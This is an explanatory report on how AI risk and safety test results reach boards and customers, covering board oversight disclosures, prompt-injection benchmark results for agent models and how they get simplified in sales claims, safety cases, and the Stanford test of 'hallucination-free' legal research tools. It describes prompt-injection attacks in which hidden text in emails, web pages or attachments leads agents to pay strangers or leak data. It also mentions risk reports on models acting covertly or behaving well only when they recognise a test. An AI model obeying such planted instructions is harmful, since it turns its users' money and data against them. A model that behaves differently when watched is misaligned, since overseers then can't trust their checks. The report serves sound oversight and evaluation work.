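In January 1986 the space shuttle Challenger broke apart shortly after launch, killing all seven people on board. *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, the physicist Richard Feynman's appendix to the report of the presidential commission that investigated, and on which he sat, compares estimates of the chance of losing the shuttle and its crew on a flight. Working engineers put it at roughly 1 in 100 and managers at 1 in 100,000. If the managers had been right, NASA could have launched a shuttle every day for 300 years and expected to lose only one. NASA eventually flew 135 missions and lost two shuttles, about 1 in 68, so the engineers were much closer.

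Past success had made NASA less careful. The rubber O-ring seals in the booster rockets had eroded before without causing a disaster, and officials took this as evidence that the design was resilient. Motherboard's *The Challenger Disaster's Minority Report* quotes Feynman's comparison with Russian roulette, where surviving the first shot "is little comfort for the next". Feynman also found that NASA's flight review standards had a "gradually decreasing strictness".

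Ali and colleagues interviewed a director at a large technology company, whom they call Siva. He had never consulted the company's fairness team and said that fairness issues "rarely surface" because the company was well managed, although academics had publicly criticised it several times for racial bias in its algorithms. Like the NASA officials, Siva took not hearing about problems as evidence of safety, when it may only have meant that nobody had reported them to him.

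The comparison is weaker in other respects. Feynman could see the disagreement because both groups had estimated the probability of the same event, but AI companies often describe their largest risks in words. When Anthropic moved one of its risk estimates from "very low" to "low", readers could not tell what probability either term meant. An engineer and an executive could both call a risk "low" even if their probability estimates differed by a factor of a thousand.

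AI companies know more about some kinds of failure than NASA knew about shuttle failures, and less about others. They can count hallucinations across a huge number of conversations and quickly correct a bad estimate. They have no comparable record of AI-assisted biological attacks, so neither engineers nor managers can check their estimates of that risk against experience. A good safety record is also weaker evidence about the next model than about the next flight of the same shuttle, because developers replace their models every few months and attackers change their methods when a defence works.

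Executives aren't always more optimistic than engineers. Dario Amodei warns publicly about the dangers of AI, and some engineers at AI companies presumably think the warnings are exaggerated. Feynman's appendix therefore gives boards a good reason to ask engineers and managers for separate numerical estimates, but boards can't use it to predict which group will be right.

### What companies disclose about board oversight

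Listed companies describe their boards' work on AI mainly in annual reports and proxy statements, which shareholders receive before a vote. *Disclosure of AI-related impacts, risks, and opportunities*, by Allison-Hope, Beech and Bell, published by Partnership on AI in November 2025, analyses 50 large companies, half of them in technology, using more than 200 formal reports and policies. Overall, 58% of the companies disclosed that the board or one of its committees discussed AI, with little difference between technology companies (60%) and the rest (56%). Only ten companies, four of them in technology, reported that directors had taken part in training or similar learning on responsible AI.

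The researchers counted generously, giving credit for any relevant wording and including borderline cases. Almost none of what the companies disclosed about AI's effects on people included numbers. Some formal reports mentioned a model or system card but left out its findings. An investor could therefore learn from these reports that the board discusses AI, but not how the company's models performed in tests.

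Larger companies are much more likely to disclose that their boards oversee AI risk. The accounting and consulting firm EY examined 80 of the Fortune 100, the largest American companies by revenue. According to Corporate Compliance Insights' *AI oversight disclosures triple as boards elevate technology governance*, 48% of them named AI risk as part of the board's oversight in 2025, up from 16% a year earlier. ISS Governance's *Mind the Governance Gap* covered a wider group of 3,048 American companies and found such disclosures at 245 of them, or 8%, in January 2026.

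*Seven Questions Boards Should Ask After the 2026 Proxy Season* (Henderson and Smith, 2026) reports that 37% of companies in the S&P 500, an index of large listed American companies, cited AI experience for at least one director, up from 11% in 2022. But companies cited it for only 5% of all directors, so even a board with some experience probably has just one or two people who could question a test result. The standard for what counts as AI experience may also be low, since *Proxy Season Trends & Takeaways* (Morrison, 2025) notes that descriptions of it varied widely among the Fortune 100. According to *In the S&P 500, Disclosure of AI Risks Surges* (PR Newswire, 2026), the Conference Board, a business research group, found AI expertise among only 2.7% of S&P 500 directors in 2025, although 83% of the companies were disclosing AI as a risk by then.

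Morrison reports that S&P 500 companies that assign AI oversight to a particular committee most often choose the audit committee. EY's review of the Fortune 100 in *Cyber and AI Oversight Disclosures* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2025) found that companies tend to disclose less about AI oversight when the audit committee handles it than when a technology or governance committee does. In a survey cited in *US AI Oversight Through Three Lenses* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2026), 49% of American investors wanted companies to write AI oversight into a committee's charter or a similar document. A charter would establish who is responsible, but the committee could still receive only colour-coded ratings.

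### How much detail a board needs

Executives decide on budgets and launch dates, and they have little time for each decision. A finding that isn't connected to one of those decisions is easy to ignore, which is why Kate talked about better products. Many directors would also struggle with the raw results. In PwC's *2026 Annual Corporate Directors Survey*, 71% of about 600 directors of American public companies said their boards needed stronger AI skills. Safety teams therefore have good reason to report what could happen to the business and its customers, and what the company could do about it.

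More detail doesn't guarantee that anyone notices the important part. Anthropic's admission about Fable 5's weakened answers, for example, was a single paragraph in a very long system card. A board that received every test report in full could easily miss something like that.

A short report can still include the important conditions. The board paper on the invented email agent could have read: "In tests, 3% of malicious emails made the agent pay a stranger, rising to 20% when the instruction was in an attachment. Attackers can send as many emails as they like. The approval step meant to prevent this has not been built yet." Directors need no technical training to understand this, and it lets them choose between delaying the launch and selling the agent with payments switched off.

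Directors can't tell from a summary what its author left out, which is the main argument for letting them talk to the testers. A director who asked "Which attacks worked best?" would have quickly heard about the attachments. Managers also have an interest in the launch, so a board that hears only from them will tend to hear that the product is ready. Participants in a workshop held by Rakova and colleagues wanted better channels between employees, leaders and boards. They also wanted people at several levels, including directors, to have the power to stop an AI system.

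Direct access to the board also has problems. A persuasive specialist could draw the board's attention to a minor risk, and directors with little technical knowledge might not realise that it is minor. Employees may also soften their account if it contradicts the manager who decides whether they are promoted. Ali and colleagues' interviews suggest that fear of retaliation is common, so employees who meet the board privately would need protection from it.

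Outside evaluators, even those embedded in a company, have less to fear from its managers, although they may depend on them for access and future work. More of them may soon be involved. Reuters reported in December that six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, had agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of the year under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments from September 2026. EY's *What boards need to know about the White House Accord* (Duggan, 2026) advises directors to oversee AI more actively. That will be harder if the auditors report only to management, because directors will still be reading a summary by the people whose work the auditors checked.

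## What is lost when a test result becomes a sales claim?

Outsiders can often trace how a test result changes on its way to customers, because the seller publishes each version, but they can rarely do this for a result sent to a company's board. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 on September 1, 2026, with a system card that has a long section on prompt injection, in which hidden text misleads an AI agent. The sales page replaces that section with a general statement about testing.

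### From the system card to the sales page

The main result comes from the Gray Swan benchmark, which Anthropic also used for Haiku 5.5. Gray Swan runs public competitions in which people try to mislead AI agents, and keeps the attacks that work on many models. The test of Fable 5.1 used 1,804 attacks in 37 scenarios, in which the agent wrote code, used software tools or operated a computer through the screen. Anthropic reports that a single attempt succeeded 0.1% of the time, and that an attacker with 15 attempts succeeded at least once 1.0% of the time.

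As with Haiku 5.5, Gray Swan tested the model without the special defences against prompt injection in Anthropic's own products, so customers of those products should be better protected. But Anthropic required Gray Swan to leave on its filters for cybersecurity and biology, which passed 23% of the runs to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. With 15 attempts, attackers succeeded 4.1% of the time when the agent operated a computer, but only 0.3% when it wrote code. The single-attempt rate rests on just five successes in 7,124 runs, so two or three more would have raised it by about half.

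The first change is in the card itself. Its executive summary credits the result to Mythos 5.1, the same model with looser safeguards for vetted users, but Anthropic ran these tests on Fable 5.1, the version for general customers. Anthropic's launch announcement, *Made with Fable 5.1*, repeats the slip. It probably matters little here, since attackers did about equally well whether Fable 5.1 or the older model answered.

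The announcement opens with price, data retention and less intrusive safeguards, all areas customers had complained about. Axios thought this could become the "new playbook" for releasing a model. Much further down, Anthropic calls the model "our most robust model to date on an external prompt injection benchmark". The claim is accurate, but readers can't tell from it whether the model fails once in ten attempts or once in a thousand.

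The sales page now describes Fable 5.2, which replaced Fable 5.1 in November, and Anthropic gives no figure for prompt injection there.

| Detail | System card | Launch announcement | Sales page (Fable 5.2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failure rate | 0.1% for one attempt, 1.0% within 15 | – | – |
| Test set | 1,804 attacks in 37 scenarios | An unnamed external benchmark | – |
| Safeguards | Injection defences off, other filters on | – | – |
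| Comparison | Earlier Claude models and rivals | Earlier Claude models | – |
| Uncertainty | Five successes in 7,124 runs | – | – |

Anthropic also left out a comparison with rival models that would have helped it. On the same benchmark, attackers with 15 attempts succeeded 9.2% of the time against the strongest rival, Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash, and between 24% and 53% of the time against most others.

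The announcement also left out tests on which Fable 5.1 did worse than cheaper models from the same company. In a test of web-browsing agents without safeguards, 2.64% of attacks succeeded against Fable 5.1, compared with 0.28% against Claude Sonnet 5. A customer who relied on the announcement to find the model that was hardest to mislead could have chosen the wrong one. With auto mode, which checks what the agent reads and blocks risky actions, no attack succeeded against either model. Using auto mode therefore mattered more for this customer than the choice of model, but neither the announcement's sentence on prompt injection nor the sales page mentions it.

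### How the conditions change the number

In July, Anthropic reported that attackers with 15 attempts succeeded 2.0% of the time against Claude Opus 5. In September, it reported 4.8% for the same model. By then, Gray Swan had added nine scenarios and 670 attacks, and the new test let Anthropic's filters pass some requests to an older model. A sales claim that quoted the July figure would have been out of date in less than six weeks.

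The coding tests vary far more. Shade, Gray Swan's automated attacker that learns from its attempts, succeeded in 0.56% of attempts against Opus 5 in the July card and 2.68% in the September card. Gray Swan then trained a stronger version for longer, which succeeded 90.93% of the time. Anthropic considers this last test much harsher than real life, because the attacker trains on the same 40 scenarios it later attacks, whereas a real attacker usually doesn't know the target's set-up. All three results are genuine, but a seller who is free to omit the test conditions can quote whichever one helps the sale.

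Even the phrase "with safeguards on" can be misleading. The stronger Shade succeeded in 56.87% of attempts against Fable 5.1. All the successful attacks came from requests that a filter had passed to Opus 4.8, and none came from the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself. A filter meant to stop people using the model for cyberattacks had therefore made customers' coding agents easier to attack. A different safeguard, which looks for hidden instructions in what the agent reads, cut the attack success rate to 12.80%.

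Tests can also contain mistakes. In July, Anthropic reported a 0.39% attack success rate against Opus 5 when the model operated a computer with extended reasoning switched off. Gray Swan later discovered that some runs labelled this way had used extended reasoning, and the corrected figure in September was 3.57%. Readers could notice the change only because Anthropic had published the setting along with the result.

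Journalists and staff also simplify results. In the July browser test, no attack succeeded against Opus 5 in any of 129 scenarios with auto mode on. Without safeguards, attackers succeeded in 11 of them. The Decoder, a technology news site, gave the number of scenarios in its article, but its headline suggested that the model "may have solved" browser-based prompt injection. Boris Cherny, who created Anthropic's coding tool, called Opus 5 "our least prompt injectable model yet" in a post that Willison (2026) quotes, and said the result was "a bit buried in the system card". ClawSouls' blog post *The most exciting line was buried in a system card* notes that the near-zero rate Cherny described was for the model with added defences. A business that builds its own agent on the model without those defences would not get that rate.

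### What a small failure rate means for a customer

Suppose each attempt to mislead an agent succeeds with probability p, and the attempts are independent, so that the result of one tells you nothing about the next. The chance that all of n attempts fail is (1 − p)^n, so the chance that at least one succeeds is:

1 − (1 − p)^n

If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 100 attempts is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%. At 0.1%, the rate for Fable 5.1, the chance is about 10% after 100 attempts and 63% after 1,000, and sending a thousand emails costs an attacker almost nothing.

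For ordinary errors, a business usually cares more about the total than the error rate. A system that gets 0.1% of invoices wrong will make about 50 errors a month if it processes 50,000 invoices in that time. A vendor could describe it as "99.9% accurate", but a manager needs the monthly count to decide how many staff to assign to corrections.

Errors average 50 a month whether or not they are independent. If they are independent, most months will have between about 36 and 64. If they share a cause, such as one supplier's unusual invoice layout, the business might see almost none for months and then several hundred at once.

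Successful prompt injections cluster in the same way. When Opus 5 operated a computer in the July tests, 15 of 2,800 attempts succeeded (0.54%), all in one of the 14 scenarios. Each scenario had 200 attempts, so if every attempt had had the same independent chance of success, about nine scenarios would have had at least one. VentureBeat reports a similar pattern for an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6. When it worked through a graphical interface, the success rate was 17.8% for one attempt and only 78.6% after 200, whereas independent attempts would almost certainly have succeeded within a few dozen tries.

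When some set-ups are much weaker than others, the formula overstates the chance that a random customer will suffer at least one successful attack, but badly understates it for a customer whose set-up resembles the weak one. In Opus 5's one vulnerable scenario, 7.5% of attempts succeeded, about 14 times the average.

Clustering also matters when many customers use the same model. Anthropic gives the example of one email sent to a thousand inboxes, which would compromise every agent that summarised it. Such an email is less likely to cause any harm than a thousand unrelated attacks, but if it works, it compromises all those agents on the same day. Those odds may suit a single customer, but they should worry the seller, or an insurer that covers many of its customers.

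If an attacker learns from each failure, later attempts are more likely to succeed than the first, and the formula instead underestimates the risk. But repeated attempts are also easier to detect, which makes the attacker less likely to succeed. Nobody can work out the net effect from a single percentage, so buyers should ask for the measured success rate after 1, 10 and 100 attempts, and for the number of scenarios in which at least one attack succeeded.

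### Outcome, process and comparison claims

Outcome claims need a test that resembles the customer's own use, along with the starting rate, the number of attempts and the safeguards in force. The choice of test alone can greatly change the result. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol failed on about 0.05% of attacks typed directly into the chat, but on 3.77% of those hidden in material that an agent processes. OpenAI published both figures, but a seller who quoted only the first to a company that wants an agent to read its email would understate the failure rate by a factor of about 75.

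Absolute promises are the hardest to support. If a company calls its legal research tool "hallucination-free", one invented citation refutes the claim. Checking thousands of citations and finding them all correct would only show that errors are rare.

Process claims describe what the seller does, as in "we red-team every model". To support one, a company needs records of who tested each model, how long they had, what they found and whether they could delay the release. A process claim can be true even if the product is unsafe, because a company can test every model, find serious failures in one and release it anyway. Anthropic goes further on its sales page, where it says that it tests models "to ensure they meet" its standards. To check that, a reader would need to know what score counts as failing.

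Experts have the same difficulty. In November, Mowshowitz (2026), a blogger who goes through Anthropic's system cards in detail, reviewed the newest one in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, including its study of how much the model helped teams with advanced biology. Mowshowitz agreed that the model had not reached the company's next risk threshold, but wanted to know what higher number would have triggered it. If a company doesn't set a pass mark in advance, it can interpret almost any result as a pass.

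A comparative claim such as "the safest model" should rest on the same test, run under the same conditions for every rival, and should give the actual rates as well as the ranking. An earlier model, Claude Opus 4.5, resisted prompt injection better than its competitors, but The Decoder reports that attackers still succeeded 63% of the time when they had 100 attempts. Even the best model available was therefore a poor choice for unsupervised work with hostile material. Anthropic's *Mitigating the risk of prompt injections in browser use* says that Opus 4.5 "sets a new standard" and, two sentences later, that prompt injection is "far from a solved problem". That short caveat prevents the most likely misunderstanding of the first statement, that the problem had been solved.

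Competing models are hard to test under equal conditions. Gray Swan tests Claude models without their special defences but tests rivals through their public services, which may include such defences, so the comparison could understate Anthropic's lead. Attacks also tend to work best on the models they were developed against, so Anthropic stopped reporting scores for older models that had been targets in recent competitions.

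Two reasonable tests can produce opposite rankings. OpenAI sells GPT-5.6 in three variants, Sol, Terra and Luna. In OpenAI's own test of hidden instructions, Luna was the hardest to mislead, at 2.94%, compared with 3.32% for Terra and 3.77% for Sol. In the Gray Swan results that Anthropic published in July, Sol was the hardest to mislead. Attackers succeeded within 15 attempts 20.0% of the time against Sol, 30.4% against Terra and 43.9% against Luna. A customer told to buy OpenAI's "safest" variant would need to ask which test the seller meant.

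### The case for simple claims

A sales page can't include a whole system card, and most customers wouldn't want it to. The card for Fable 5.1 is more than 200 pages long. A buyer comparing six suppliers needs to find out quickly which ones deserve a closer look, and at that stage it is fair for a supplier to say "our most robust model to date" and link to the evidence.

A precise number can mislead more than a vague statement. If Anthropic put "56.87% attack success" on its sales page, many readers would conclude that its coding agent fails more than half the time. The figure is for a specially trained attacker with 200 attempts per scenario, without the defences in Anthropic's own products. A rival that had never run such a test would look safer by comparison. Companies that expected this would have a reason to run easier tests or publish less.

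These arguments justify leaving out most details, but not those that would change what the buyer does. Few customers would act differently if they knew that the benchmark had 37 scenarios rather than 28, but many would if they knew that auto mode stopped every attack in the browser test, or that agents operating a computer were much easier to mislead than agents writing code. Before cutting a condition, sellers could check whether knowing it would change the buyer's decision, and ask someone outside the marketing team to check too.

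### Linking a claim to its evidence

A seller can serve both kinds of reader by publishing the claim in layers. The sales page gives the result and its most important condition in a sentence or two. It links to a short page that lists the model version, date, test, number of attempts, safeguards, comparison and any worse result that a buyer should know about. That page links to the relevant section of the system card, so experts don't have to search the whole document.

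Anthropic already publishes most of what is needed, including plain-language summaries on its Transparency Hub, but the Fable sales page links straight to the full card. Willison's post on Cherny's remark gave the page number, which Anthropic could easily have done itself.

The layers help only if they agree. The person who ran the test should approve the sentence on the sales page, since they are the most likely to notice if it credits the wrong version of a model. Each claim also needs an owner who will update it when the evidence changes. Otherwise, a figure like the 2.0% for Opus 5 could stay in sales presentations long after the company has published a higher one.

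Most buyers will probably read only the first layer, but a customer's security adviser, a journalist or a competitor may read the rest. A marketing team that expects this has a reason to write more carefully. However, a company that leaves out the middle layer faces no obvious penalty and may close the sale sooner.

### Safety cases

Layered disclosure lets readers find the evidence, but they still have to work out why it supports the claim. A safety case includes that reasoning. It states that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use, presents the evidence, and explicitly argues how the evidence supports the claim. Nuclear and railway operators have long written safety cases for regulators.

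Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) follows much the same pattern. One part assesses the risk that a model trusted with important work acts against its developer's intentions. Anthropic supports its overall assessment of this risk with eight numbered claims, the first of which is that its models are unlikely to have strong abilities to act covertly. A separate list of limitations includes the possibility that these abilities are stronger than the company believes, so a critic can see which claim would fail if they were.

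The structure also makes visible assumptions that would be hard to see in ordinary prose. Anthropic's third claim is that undetected severe, pervasive misalignment is "very unlikely". It gives four reasons, and rates each as making the problem only "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely" by itself. Several moderate reasons can add up to a strong one, but only if they are at least partly independent. If all four relied on tests that a model could recognise and behave well for, they could all be wrong together.

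The main claim in a safety case for a business's email agent might be that hidden instructions are unlikely to cause serious loss. The supporting claims could be that the model rarely obeys such instructions, that added defences catch most of the remaining attacks, that the agent can't send money without a person's approval, and that staff would quickly notice a breach. The seller's tests provide evidence about the first two. Only the customer can provide evidence for the others, because they depend on the permissions it grants and how closely its staff watch the agent.

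The case would also have to explain how the defences work together. The September results suggest that it would be unsafe to multiply the failure rates of the model and the added defence to get a very small combined rate, because that assumes they fail independently. Against the stronger Shade, the added defence removed more than three-quarters of the successful attacks on Fable 5.1, but less than a fifth of those on Sonnet 5. The seller should therefore test the model and its defences together, as Anthropic did in its browser test.

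A company that writes a safety case still wants to reach a particular conclusion, and may look harder for supporting evidence than for problems. The advantage of a safety case over a set of test results is that an outside expert can challenge a particular step in the argument.

### A vague claim rewritten

When it launched Claude Fable 5 in June, Anthropic described it as a model that it had "made safe for general use". Given the filters that came with it, "safe" seems to refer mainly to preventing misuse, but a customer could easily take it to mean that the model protects a company's data. No single test could support both meanings, so a better claim has to name one harm and one use. For a business that wants Fable 5.1 to work in a web browser, the sales page could say:

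> Web pages can contain hidden instructions meant to mislead an AI agent. Before we released Claude Fable 5.1 in September 2026, we tested it against 1,100 such attempts in Claude Cowork. None succeeded with auto mode on, and 29 succeeded with our safeguards off. New attacks may still work, so we recommend keeping auto mode on and having a person approve payments and any transfer of confidential data.

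The sentence about the 1,100 attempts would link to the conditions:

> We made ten attempts in each of 110 test environments, with extended reasoning on. We developed the attacks against an older model, Claude Opus 4.7, and did not adapt them to Fable 5.1. A program checked whether each attack had worked. All 29 successes were in low-severity scenarios, and 21 came in sessions our filters had passed to older models. These results do not apply to coding, where a stronger, specially trained attacker succeeded in 12.8% of attempts even with our defence against hidden instructions on. Full results are on pages 84–89 of the system card.

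A buyer with no technical training can act on the first passage by switching on auto mode and requiring approval for payments. An expert who reads the second will see its main weakness, that nobody tailored the browser attacks to the model on sale, and can ask Anthropic for a test with tailored attacks.

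## What happened when "hallucination-free" legal research tools were tested?

In 2023 and 2024, the main sellers of legal research software told law firms that their new AI tools avoided hallucinations. Researchers from Stanford and Yale then put 202 legal questions to three of these tools, which gave false or wrongly sourced answers to between 17% and 33% of them. The best-known promise, from LexisNexis, could be literally true and still mislead a lawyer about what the product did.

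### What the sellers promised

Law firms had reason to worry about hallucinations. In 2023 a New York lawyer faced sanctions over a brief that cited cases ChatGPT had invented, and a study of general-purpose chatbots found that they hallucinated on 58% to 82% of legal questions. LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters, which owns Westlaw, had long dominated the American legal research market, and both already held large databases of real cases and statutes that an AI tool could consult.

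LexisNexis put Lexis+ AI on general sale in October 2023, promising "hallucination-free" linked legal citations, according to LawNext's *LexisNexis Rolls Out Lexis+ AI for General Availability* (2023). Wellen, a LexisNexis vice president, went further in *How Lexis+ AI Delivers Hallucination-Free Linked Legal Citations*, calling them "100% hallucination-free", but conceded that no AI tool could be 100% accurate. Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2024), who tested the tools in *Hallucination-Free?*, collected similar statements from other sellers. Casetext, which Thomson Reuters bought for $650 million, wrote that its assistant "does not make up facts, or 'hallucinate'". Thomson Reuters said it avoided hallucinations "by relying on the trusted content within Westlaw".

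These promises rested on retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). A chatbot without RAG answers from what it learned in training, and may produce a case name that sounds right but isn't. With RAG, the software first searches a database for documents that match the question, then gives them to the model along with the question so that it can base its answer on their text. A seller can add a final check that every case in the answer exists in the database, as LexisNexis did.

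That check should catch nearly all invented cases, but it can't establish that a real case supports the claim it is cited for. Mike Dahn, head of product management at Westlaw, said in a February 2024 podcast that RAG "dramatically reduces hallucinations to nearly zero". His next sentence was about made-up case names and statutes, so he probably meant only those by "hallucinations". A lawyer who heard only the first sentence could easily have thought it covered every kind of wrong answer.

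### How the researchers graded the answers

Magesh and colleagues publicly registered their questions on March 22, 2024, before running them, so that nobody could accuse them of keeping only those the tools got wrong. Eighty were general research questions, some of them from practice papers for the bar exam. The answers to another 70 depended on place or time, for example because courts disagreed or had overruled an earlier case. Thirty asked for simple facts, such as who wrote an opinion. The last 22 contained a mistake. One, for example, asked for a case showing that a pedestrian can be charged with theft for absorbing sunlight meant for someone's solar panels.

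The researchers pasted each question into the products by hand. For comparison, they gave the same questions to OpenAI's GPT-4, which had no database to search, and told it not to hedge.

The researchers first marked each answer as correct, incorrect or a refusal. One false statement made the whole answer incorrect, but an accurate answer counted as correct even if it left things out. They then checked the sources of the correct answers. An answer was "grounded" if its sources supported it, "ungrounded" if it cited none for its main points, and "misgrounded" if it cited a source that didn't support them or didn't apply. They counted incorrect and misgrounded answers as hallucinations, and refusals and ungrounded answers as incomplete. A fourth person, who had not seen the original grades, graded a sample of 48 answers and agreed with the original grade on 85.4% of them.

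| Product | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 33% |
| Ask Practical Law AI (Thomson Reuters) | 20% | 62% | 17% |

GPT-4 hallucinated more often than any of the three tools, so the sellers were right that their products reduced hallucinations. But Practical Law matched Lexis+ AI's 17% only because it answered so few questions. Excluding incomplete answers, the hallucination rates in the table work out to about 21% for Lexis+ AI, 44% for Westlaw and 46% for Practical Law. Magesh and colleagues found that when Westlaw and Practical Law, the two Thomson Reuters products, did answer, they were not significantly more trustworthy than GPT-4.

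Westlaw's answers were also longer, averaging 350 words to Lexis+ AI's 219, which gave them more chances to include an error. If every word were equally likely to introduce an error, Lexis+ AI's rate would have risen from 21% to about 31% had its answers been as long as Westlaw's. Length therefore seems to explain less than half of the gap.

The two products also tended to fail for different reasons. Poor searches contributed to 47% of Lexis+ AI's hallucinations but only 20% of Westlaw's. Westlaw often found relevant documents but misinterpreted them. Reasoning errors, which a better database would not have fixed, contributed to 61% of its hallucinations.

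### A real citation for the wrong rule

Lexis+ AI failed on a question about whether police may search a car without a warrant when the driver can't produce identification. It answered that a limited search of places where the driver might have hidden a wallet is reasonable. It described *Arturo D.*, a California case in which the court upheld such a search, and cited *People v. Lopez* in support. *Lopez* is a real case that discusses *Arturo D.*, but it overturned that decision.

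This answer could pass every automatic check, because *Lopez* exists, is in the database, and closely matches the text of the question. Matching text by similar wording can't easily distinguish a court that is applying a rule from one that is describing a rule in order to abolish it. A defence lawyer who trusted the answer might have told a client not to challenge the search, when the cited case was the best reason to challenge it. The lawyer would have had to read *Lopez* to find the mistake, which is the work the tool was supposed to save.

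LexisNexis could still defend its promise. Its chief product officer, Jeff Pfeifer, said "linked" meant that a user could review the reference through a hyperlink, and that a missing link meant the company could not validate the citation. By that definition, the *Lopez* citation was hallucination-free. Magesh and colleagues point out that LexisNexis would keep this promise even if its tool cited *Brown v. Board of Education*, the school desegregation case, in reply to every question. When they asked Lexis+ AI for notable opinions by Judge Luther A. Wilgarten, who never existed, it offered a real case by a different judge. They also mention a report that the tool had cited cases from 2025 before that year began, so LexisNexis may not always have kept even the narrow promise.

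A lawyer can discover an invented case in seconds by looking it up. It takes much longer to find a statement that its cited source doesn't support, and a working link to the source makes the statement look more trustworthy. *Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant* (2026) therefore argues that tests should examine whether the authority cited for each important statement supports it. A link can't establish this, because whether a case supports a statement can depend on the jurisdiction, the date, the court and the stage of the proceedings.

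### The dispute over which product was tested

The first version of the study, released in May 2024, did not include Westlaw's main AI tool. Thomson Reuters had refused three requests for access, so the researchers instead tested Ask Practical Law AI, which draws only on the company's own guides and articles for practising lawyers.

LawNext's *Stanford Will Augment Its Study Finding That AI Legal Research Tools Hallucinate* (2024) objected that the study compared unlike products. The researchers had set LexisNexis' general research tool against a much narrower one, and had quoted Dahn's "nearly zero" without saying that Dahn was describing a different product. In one of their most striking examples, Practical Law explained why Justice Ginsburg dissented in *Obergefell*, the same-sex marriage case, although she had not dissented. When Greg Lambert of the law firm Jackson Walker asked Westlaw's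 tool the same question, it corrected the mistake. Thomson Reuters said Practical Law was not intended for this kind of research, although Magesh and colleagues note that the company marketed its content to lawyers in all major practice areas.

The objection was fair, but the new test made Thomson Reuters look worse. The company gave the researchers access to Westlaw's tool, and they ran the questions on it in late May. On May 30, Artificial Lawyer's *Stanford HAI Tests Westlaw, But The GenAI Results Look Worse!* (2024) reported that their updated paper put Westlaw's hallucination rate at 33%. Geek Law Blog's *Reflections on the Stanford HAI Report on Legal AI Research Tools*, by a critic of the first version, called the updated research "rigorous and insightful".

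Pfeifer told LawNext that the researchers had never contacted LexisNexis, that the company's own analysis found a much lower hallucination rate, and that a version released in late April fixed many of the problems. LexisNexis also used the study to advertise Lexis+ AI. *Stanford Study Finds Lexis+ AI Provides Accurate Responses* (2024), dated June 1, told customers that the tool gave accurate answers at more than three times the rate of a Thomson Reuters product. That product was Practical Law, although Stanford had published results for Westlaw two days earlier, and against Westlaw the lead was 65% to 42%. The article included Lexis+ AI's 65% accuracy rate but not its 17% hallucination rate.

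Dahn replied on a Thomson Reuters blog that the company had tested Westlaw's tool on hundreds of real research questions. Two lawyers graded each answer, a more senior one settled disagreements, and accuracy was about 90%. Dahn suggested that the Stanford questions included types "we very rarely or never see".

Both figures could be right. Stanford's 42% excludes the 25% of answers that were incomplete, and Thomson Reuters might have given some of those credit. Easier questions in Thomson Reuters' tests could explain much of the remaining gap. But Dahn's post included neither the questions nor the grades, so customers could not check the 90%. Even if that figure was correct, a lawyer who asked ten questions a day would have got about one inaccurate answer daily. The tool's home page warned that it "can occasionally produce inaccuracies", which was more accurate than "we avoid hallucinations".

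Two months later, Dahn (2024), in *How Harmful Are Errors in AI Research Results?*, proposed replacing the word "hallucinations" with "errors", because people often use "hallucinations" to mean only fabrications. The suggestion was sensible, and that narrow usage also explains how the earlier marketing could mislead.

### What hard questions can show about everyday use

Magesh and colleagues deliberately chose difficult questions, and they say their hallucination rates do not estimate how often lawyers encounter hallucinations in practice. Such an estimate would need a random sample of lawyers' real questions, which only the sellers have. The sample was also small, at 202 questions, so the margin of error is about five percentage points either way for Lexis+ AI and six or seven for Westlaw.

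Hallucination rates were also high on general research questions, including the ones from the bar exam, so trick questions don't explain the result. Only 22 questions had a false premise, and the tools were most accurate on those.

How much the difficulty of the questions matters depends on the claim. A single hallucinated answer to a fair question refutes "hallucination-free", even if lawyers rarely ask anything similar. If Thomson Reuters had claimed only that its tool was right about 90% of the time in ordinary use, the Stanford results would have given customers a reason to ask for evidence but would not have disproved the claim.

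Few customers could have produced that evidence themselves. According to Stanford HAI's *AI on Trial* (2024), the large law firm Paul Weiss spent nearly a year and a half testing an AI product without developing hard metrics, because the work of checking its answers made any efficiency gain hard to measure. In the 2025 journal version of the study, Magesh and colleagues concluded that claims of hallucination-free legal AI would remain "at best, ungrounded" until sellers provided hard evidence, and warned that sellers who made such claims might also be sued for false advertising.

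### Newer tests

All of these results are for products from early 2024, and newer evidence is patchy. *From Process to Evidence* (July 2026) found that tests of legal AI come out slowly while the products change quickly, and that the tests measure different tasks.

The most encouraging results come from *VLAIR*, published in October 2025 by Vals AI, a company that evaluates AI systems. *VLAIR* used 200 research questions written with large law firms to represent everyday work. Lawyers and law librarians graded the answers without knowing who or what had written them. Three specialised products, Alexi, Counsel Stack and Midpage, scored between 78% and 81% for accuracy, and ChatGPT scored 80%. On a combined measure of accuracy, sources and presentation, the AI products scored 74% to 78%, and lawyers working without generative AI scored 69%.

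The specialised products' main advantage over ChatGPT was in their sources, where they scored six points higher on average. This suggests that a legal database may now improve the quality of citations more than the accuracy of answers. The lawyers' lower score doesn't necessarily mean they made more mistakes, since their answers were shorter and may have lost marks for omissions.

An accuracy score of 80% in this test is not directly comparable with Lexis+ AI's 65% in 2024. Vals AI gave partial credit, reported accuracy for the questions the products could answer, and did not count hallucinations as Magesh and colleagues had. Vendors could also withdraw before publication, so the scores cover only those willing to publish them. Artificial Lawyer reported that at least one major vendor took part and then did not want its results made public. Neither LexisNexis nor Thomson Reuters appears in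 the results, and Vals AI has a commercial relationship with at least one vendor that does.

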